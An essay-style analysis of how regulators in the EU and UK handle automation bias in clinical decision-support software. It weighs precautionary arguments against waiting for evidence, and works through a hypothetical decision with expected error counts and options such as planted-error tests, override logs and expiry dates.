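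The MHRA may still have drawn the line in the right place. Doctors also leave things out when they write their own notes, often from memory at the end of a clinic. If their own notes contain five serious errors per 1,000 consultations and the reviewed drafts contain three, patients are safer with the tool even if doctors miss most of its mistakes. Comparing these error rates would be more useful than arguing about whether summarising is a medical purpose. The MHRA's guidance leaves hospitals to work out safe practices, although the manufacturer probably knows more about how often the tool is wrong.

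techUK explains that the National Commission would regulate each medical function of a product separately. A tool that drafts notes and also suggests a diagnosis would face device rules only for the diagnosis. That would spare manufacturers unnecessary work on the simpler functions, but they would also need to check how the functions interact. If the draft notes omit a symptom and the diagnosis relies on them, both could be wrong, and a doctor could be reassured because they agree.

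### Who must do what

No binding rule in the table limits how often users may follow wrong output or expressly requires a test in which some of the output is wrong.

| Who | What they must or should do | Design, information or training | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI in the EU (AI Act, Article 14), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Enable effective oversight and awareness of automation bias | Design and information | Technical documentation, but no set measure of awareness |
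| Deployers of high-risk AI in the EU (AI Act, Article 26), from the same dates | Give oversight to competent people with training, authority and support | Training and staffing | System logs and records of how they organise oversight |
| Organisations making significant decisions about people in the EU (GDPR, Article 22) | Avoid decisions that depend decisively on automated output, unless an exception applies | Design of the workflow | Evidence of how much the output determined the decision |
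| Device manufacturers in the EU (Medical Device Regulation, usually with ISO 14971 and IEC 62366-1) | Reduce foreseeable use error | Design first, then information and training | A risk management file and usability tests |
| Developers following the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's principles (not binding) | Assess the human and the AI together | Design and testing | Performance in the intended setting |
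| Device manufacturers in the UK (accepted recommendations, not yet law) | Consider human factors and report performance after sale | Design and information | Depends on MHRA guidance and any new legislation |
| Healthcare providers in the UK (accepted recommendations, not yet law) | Train staff and deliver the risk controls in their contracts | Training and workflow | Self-assessment of readiness and contract terms |
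| Users of voice tools that are not devices in the UK (MHRA advice) | Decide what information and practices safe use requires | Information and workflow | None specified |

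## Whether to require design changes before the evidence is strong

Before requiring design changes, a regulator has to ask whether automation bias exists, how much harm it does in everyday use, and whether the changes would reduce that harm. Both sides in the dispute tend to treat evidence on one question as if it answered the others.

Experiments provide strong evidence that the bias exists, but they can't show how many patients a product harms in a year. That depends on how often the product is wrong, whether a colleague catches the mistake, and how much the mistake matters to the patient. Knowing that the bias exists also isn't enough to know how to reduce it. For example, Jabbour and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations when the models were biased.

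Good evidence of harm wouldn't show which remedy to choose. Suppose an audit proved that 200 patients a year at one hospital received the wrong drug because doctors accepted wrong recommendations. The hospital would know the size of the problem, but not whether to make doctors enter their own answer before seeing the recommendation, list any missing data beside each recommendation or hire another pharmacist.

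A design can also work well without anyone knowing how much harm it prevents. ScreenTrustCAD worked well with the AI's results hidden from the first readers, but nobody measured how much those readers would have over-relied on them if they had seen the results.

The FDA and industry petitioners mixed up these questions when they argued over the agency's 2022 guidance. The agency cited evidence that the bias exists, but then favoured lists over single recommendations as a remedy, which is a separate question. The petitioners replied that the FDA knew of few adverse events, which concerns harm in use. Both sides could have been right, because they were addressing different questions.

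### The precautionary principle

People who want regulators to act early often appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Rio Declaration, issued by a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version, which says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

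In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also keeps effective drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Likewise, if a compulsory pause in decision support makes doctors more sceptical, it will prevent some errors and cause others, so the strong form, applied literally, would both require the pause and forbid it.

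Sunstein also points out that the cost of regulation can do harm by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. He cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, though he doesn't endorse any particular figure. In a hospital, regulation would do harm more directly, by taking up staff time. A 30-second wait on each of a million examinations takes about 8,300 hours that staff could have spent on other patients.

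*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that many people find the strong precautionary principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume that the natural state of things is safe. These habits could easily distort judgements about medical software. People may see an error that the software causes as a loss, but accept an error that it would have prevented as an ordinary part of medicine. The unaided doctor would then seem to be the safe option, even though she makes mistakes too.

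Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Alan Randall's argument that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. It also cites a collection of historical cases, including asbestos, in which governments ignored early warnings. These cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but the collection includes only slow responses to real dangers, so it can't show how often early warnings turn out to be false.

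The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more practical reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He proposes that a precaution should be consistent, meaning that the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Regulators should then prefer the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. Suppose a regulator requires developers to change any design that might cause clinicians to make errors. This principle would justify making doctors answer before they see the software's advice, but it would also count against doing so, because answering first might lead them to reject correct advice. A notice that a patient's record lacks information about heart valves is more likely to pass the consistency test, because it gives the doctor a reason to check one fact without making her doubt everything else.

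Philosophers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle is logically coherent. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious version conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) rejects that argument, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* re-examines the argument for cases in which people can't fully compare likelihoods or values. Comparing values is less of a problem in medicine, because the errors on both sides are of the same kind. A missed heart attack harms the patient whether her doctor followed wrong advice or refused right advice. A regulator can therefore weigh one set of errors against the other, which is close to the balancing of costs and benefits recommended in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005).

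### Reasons to act early

One reason to act early is that automation bias may be doing harm that incident reports don't capture. However, unseen harm could be used to justify almost any rule. Incident reports also don't capture benefits, such as cancers that the software helped to find. In breast screening, the results of the MASAI trial limit how large the unseen harm could be. The possibility of unseen harm is therefore a better reason to make developers and hospitals look for harm than to require any particular design.

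A second argument comes from safety engineering. Engineers put guards on saws before anyone is injured, and device standards already expect manufacturers to deal with foreseeable mistakes. Decades of experiments have shown that over-reliance is foreseeable. But engineers usually know that a guard will keep fingers away from the blade and seldom injure anyone itself, while nobody knows as much about the effects of a compulsory pause in a hospital. The comparison is a good argument for requiring features with well-understood effects and testing the others before making them compulsory.

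Acting early may also be cheaper. Computer-aided detection had become routine in American mammography years before Lehman and colleagues reported that it did not improve detection. By then, clinics had bought the software and built their work around it. Waiting costs little if a rule concerns only screen layout, which a developer can change with an update, but much more if the rule affects staffing. For example, a hospital that has given up its second readers because it uses AI would have to recruit radiologists again if a regulator later required two readings without the AI's output.

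Developers can also record what their software recommended and often what the user did next, while outside researchers may see neither. If regulators act only on strong evidence, a company that never tests for automation bias is safer from regulation than one that tests and finds a problem. Putting the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread Statement proposes, would remove the advantage of not testing.

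A developer may be unable to prove its product safe, because the hospital usually holds the patient's final diagnosis. Sunstein notes that proponents of a new activity often can't meet a general burden of proof. Requiring developers to run a specified test and publish the results would be fairer, because any competent developer could comply.

### Reasons to wait

Delay can do a lot of harm. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year could match MASAI's gain of 1.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, delaying the software by a year would mean finding about 140 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, but a design rule would still have to prevent many errors to justify the delay.

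ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from a University of Cambridge initiative on AI, calls the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy". Its argument is that much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without institutions that people trust to evaluate and regulate AI. It also warns that human oversight becomes superficial when a person is nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already settled. Both points are plausible, but ai@cam offers no estimate of how much adoption depends on regulation. A patient who needs the tool this year gains nothing from greater public trust in five years' time. How serious the objection is depends on the rule, because a test before sale may delay a product, while a requirement to keep records need not.

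Another danger is that regulators will permanently require ineffective features, such as lists of options. People could also defend rules requiring them for reasons unrelated to safety. Sunstein describes European farmers who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors that relied more on genetically modified crops. Similarly, a software company whose product already had the required feature would have a commercial reason to support such a rule.

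But waiting can make a bad design permanent too. Many products show their advice immediately because that is quick and convenient, not because anyone has shown it to be safest. Once hospitals have organised their work around that design, it becomes the standard without any regulator having chosen it, and it can be harder to undo than a rule, which the regulator can repeal.

The most direct objection is that a rule may make users refuse correct advice, as cognitive forcing probably did to a small extent in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that systematic overcorrection of this kind could bias people against AI output, which would defeat the purpose of removing bias from their decisions.

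Some defenders of precaution would accept this loss because they think a government's duty not to cause harm outweighs its duty to do good, which makes approving harmful software worse than forgoing the benefits of useful software. Steel rejects this argument because imposing a regulation is also an action. If a required pause leads doctors to refuse advice that would have saved patients, the regulator has helped to cause those deaths. A better argument for precaution is that some designs avoid this trade-off. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' hardest mazes, the drawn path raised people's overall accuracy.

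Finally, regulators could use weak psychological evidence to extend their powers. Laux and Ruschemeier cite legal scholars who complain that demonstrated cognitive biases have "grown like weeds in a vacant lot", and report that scholars disagree about how the law can reduce them. A regulator that treats software as a medical device because people over-rely on it might also cite anchoring as a reason to regulate printed risk charts.

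This is a good reason to let legislators set the limits of a regulator's authority. It is a weaker reason for the regulator to do nothing within those limits, because it can act on weak evidence and admit that the evidence is weak. Some philosophers think regulators should give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety, but critics object that this distorts people's beliefs. Regulators can avoid the problem by estimating the risk as accurately as they can, and then deciding how likely the harm must be before they act. Steel explains that the amount of evidence needed can depend on how serious each kind of mistake would be. A scientific journal might want 95% confidence before publishing a claim that the bias is large, while a regulator might reasonably act on a one-in-three chance that it is. If the regulator publishes its estimate, critics can challenge a specific figure.

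### A worked decision

A hypothetical example shows how these arguments combine. A regulator is considering whether to require a step that makes users think before accepting software's advice. The step would prevent 300 errors a year if automation bias is small and 3,000 if it is large. Either way, it would also cause 950 errors a year by leading users to reject correct advice. All the errors are equally harmful.

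The step therefore does a net harm of 650 errors a year if the bias is small, and a net good of 2,050 if it is large. If $p$ is the chance that the bias is large, then

$$\text{average net gain per year}=300(1-p)+3000p-950=2700p-650$$

The gain is zero when $p$ is about 24%, so the regulator only has to judge whether $p$ is above or below that figure. This partly answers Steel's concern that people can use scientific uncertainty to delay a decision indefinitely.

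Now suppose the chance is 50%. On average, the step then prevents 700 more errors a year than it causes. The regulator could require the step permanently. It could wait a year for a study that settles whether the bias is large, and require the step only if it is. Or it could require the step now and withdraw it after a year if the study finds that the bias is small.

| Policy | Average net errors prevented in the first year | In each later year | Total after 3 years | Total after 10 years |
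|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the step permanently | 700 | 700 | 2,100 | 7,000 |
| Wait for the study, then choose | 0 | 1,025 | 2,050 | 9,225 |
| Require the step now, then revise | 700 | 1,025 | 2,750 | 9,925 |

The figure of 1,025 is half of 2,050, because the regulator has an even chance of learning that the step is worthwhile and otherwise does without it. Waiting overtakes permanent action when

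$$1025(T-1)=700T$$

which gives a $T$ of about 3.2 years. Requiring the step now and revising the rule later is better than either, since patients benefit during the study and the regulator can still correct a mistake.

#### What the study is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves decisions. In this example, a conclusive study is worth 325 errors a year, because there is an even chance that it will prevent a rule that would do a net harm of 650 errors a year. If the regulator were already 90% sure that the bias was large, the study would be worth only 65 errors a year. It would be worth most, about 490, if the chance of a large bias were 24%, because the regulator would then have no reason to prefer either choice. Research is therefore most useful when the decision is close, which is not necessarily when scientists are most uncertain.

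The case for waiting also depends heavily on how accurate the study is. If it gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, a regulator that followed its result would prevent an average of 755 errors a year, barely more than the 700 prevented by requiring the step permanently. A regulator that waited a year for this study would take nearly 14 years to prevent as many errors in total as one that required the step from the start.

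A study that was right 75% of the time would not change the regulator's decision. Even if it found the bias was small, there would still be a 25% chance that the bias was large. That is above the break-even point, so the regulator would require the step anyway. People who call for more research before any rule should therefore say what result would change the decision and whether the proposed study could produce it.

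#### When revising the rule would fail

One of the two conditions for the best policy in the table is that the regulator can compare people who use the step with people who don't. Researchers couldn't make that comparison if every hospital had to adopt the step on the same day. The regulator could exempt a randomly chosen fifth of hospitals for the first year. If those hospitals handled a fifth of the cases, the average gain that year would fall from 700 errors avoided to 560, but researchers could run the study. It would measure the effect of the step itself as well as the size of the bias.

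The regulator must also be willing to withdraw the rule. By the time the study ends, companies may have redesigned their products and officials may have publicly defended the rule. Suppose there is an even chance that the regulator will keep the rule after learning that the bias is small. The average gain in later years then falls from 1,025 errors to about 860, and waiting for the study becomes the better policy after a little more than five years.

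#### Whether the step works

So far, the example has assumed that the step works as expected. At even odds on the size of the bias, a working step prevents 1,650 errors a year and causes 950. If the step had only a 50% chance of working but always caused the 950 errors, it would prevent an average of 825 and do more harm than good. To expect a net benefit, the regulator would need to be at least 58% confident that the step worked. Evidence about whether the step works can therefore matter as much as evidence about the size of the bias.

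#### Rules that ignore probability

Some philosophers interpret precaution through decision rules that don't use probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. If the step prevents every error caused by over-reliance, the worst case is 950 errors with it and 3,000 without it, so maximin favours the step. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Requiring the step could lead to up to 650 more errors than not requiring it, while not requiring it could lead to up to 2,050 more than requiring it, so this rule favours the step too.

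Both rules would recommend the step even if the chance of a large bias were only 5%, when the step would cause an average of 515 more errors a year than it prevented. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen Gardiner's proposal to use maximin only when people know almost nothing about the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would otherwise risk a realistic and unacceptable outcome. The example doesn't meet the condition about gains, because going without the step spares patients 650 errors a year if the bias is small, and they have good reason to care about that.

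### Options between acting and waiting

A regulator has many options besides imposing a design or waiting. Some produce evidence, and others limit the damage if a rule turns out to be wrong.

| Option | What it could achieve | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with planted errors before approval | Show whether users of a product follow its wrong advice, and whether another design helps | Clinicians' time and some delay | Users may be more careful in a test than at work |
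| Logs of accepted and overridden advice | Show how reliance changes over time | Record-keeping and expert review | The logs may not show which advice was right |
| A performance target | Reduce errors while leaving the design to the developer | A test of every product it covers | The test may be too small, or experts may disagree about the right answers |
| An expiry date | Make the regulator reconsider the rule | Uncertainty for developers | A useful rule may lapse because nobody studied it |
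| Strictness scaled to severity and time pressure | Put the burden where errors do most harm | More complicated rules | Developers may understate the risk of their products |

#### Tests with planted errors

Before approving a product, a regulator could require its developer to test how often clinicians follow wrong advice. If 80 clinicians each saw one planted error and 30% followed it, the true rate would probably be within about ten percentage points of 30%. The test should also include correct advice and an unaided baseline, as the better experiments do.

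The regulator should help choose which errors the developer plants. A company that chose its own could pick obvious ones, while the product's real mistakes might be subtle. To limit the cost, the regulator could begin with products whose mistakes could kill.

#### Logging overrides

Logs cost little to collect, and they record what clinicians do at work rather than in a test. Suppose clinicians accept 90% of recommendations in a product's first month and 98% a year later. They may have stopped checking, or the software may have improved. A blind expert review of a sample of cases could show which.

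Some economists favour precautions that are useful even if the feared harm never appears. Logging is a good example, because even if automation bias turns out to be small, a hospital can use the records to check whether the software has become less accurate or performs badly for some patients. The main danger is that managers will use the logs to blame individuals, who may then reject correct advice to protect themselves.

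#### Performance targets

A regulator could set a limit on errors and let developers decide how to meet it. For example, it could require that users follow no more than 20% of planted errors and reject no more than 5% of correct recommendations. One developer might hide the advice until the user had answered, while another might show the decisive test result beside the advice. If researchers later found a better design, developers could adopt it without waiting for the regulator to change the rule.

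Small tests make such a target less reliable than it looks. With 80 planted errors, a product whose users really follow 15% of wrong advice would fail a 20% limit about 8% of the time, and one whose users really follow 25% would pass about 18% of the time. A larger test would give fewer wrong results but cost more. The limit also needs a justification, since users of a product that is hardly ever wrong could follow more than 20% of its mistakes and still do better than they would alone.

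Performance targets suit medicine better than many other fields that the EU's AI Act covers. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act combines product-safety law, which assumes that people can measure harm and set an acceptable level of risk, with the protection of fundamental rights, which aims to protect each individual as much as possible. A regulator may tolerate one missed diagnosis in every thousand scans, but it would be much harder to justify a wrongful rejection to an asylum seeker on the grounds that it fell within the permitted error rate.

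#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes withdrawal the default, so a regulator that does nothing can't keep a harmful rule by accident. In the worked example, this would protect the gain from revising the rule after the study. But a useful rule may also lapse if nobody has done the study by then. If the bias is large, each year without the step adds a net 2,050 errors. Companies that disliked the rule would also have a reason to delay the research. A regulator should therefore secure the data and the comparison group when it makes the rule.

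Permissions can be temporary too, as with the staged authorisation that Britain's National Commission recommends. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion, but this power is of little use unless somebody collects the data needed to decide when to use it.

#### Severity and time pressure

The worked example assumes that every error is equally harmful, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the step would be worth taking even if the chance of a large bias were only about 1%. If rejecting correct advice did twice as much harm as following wrong advice, that chance would have to exceed 59% for the step to be worth taking.

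The balance can differ between products, and between the recommendations of one product. A doctor who follows wrong advice to send a patient home may miss a heart attack, so making her think first could be worth considerable inconvenience. With a sepsis alarm, the greater danger may be dismissing a correct warning, because an unnecessary antibiotic usually does less harm than untreated sepsis. Requiring an extra step before doctors act on the alarm might therefore lead to deaths, though requiring one before they dismiss it might save lives.

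It is harder to write a rule for time pressure. The FDA is stricter about urgent software because a doctor may have no time to check its advice, but a compulsory pause would take some of the little time she has. For urgent software, a regulator would do better to require stronger evidence before sale and a display that lets the doctor check the advice in seconds.
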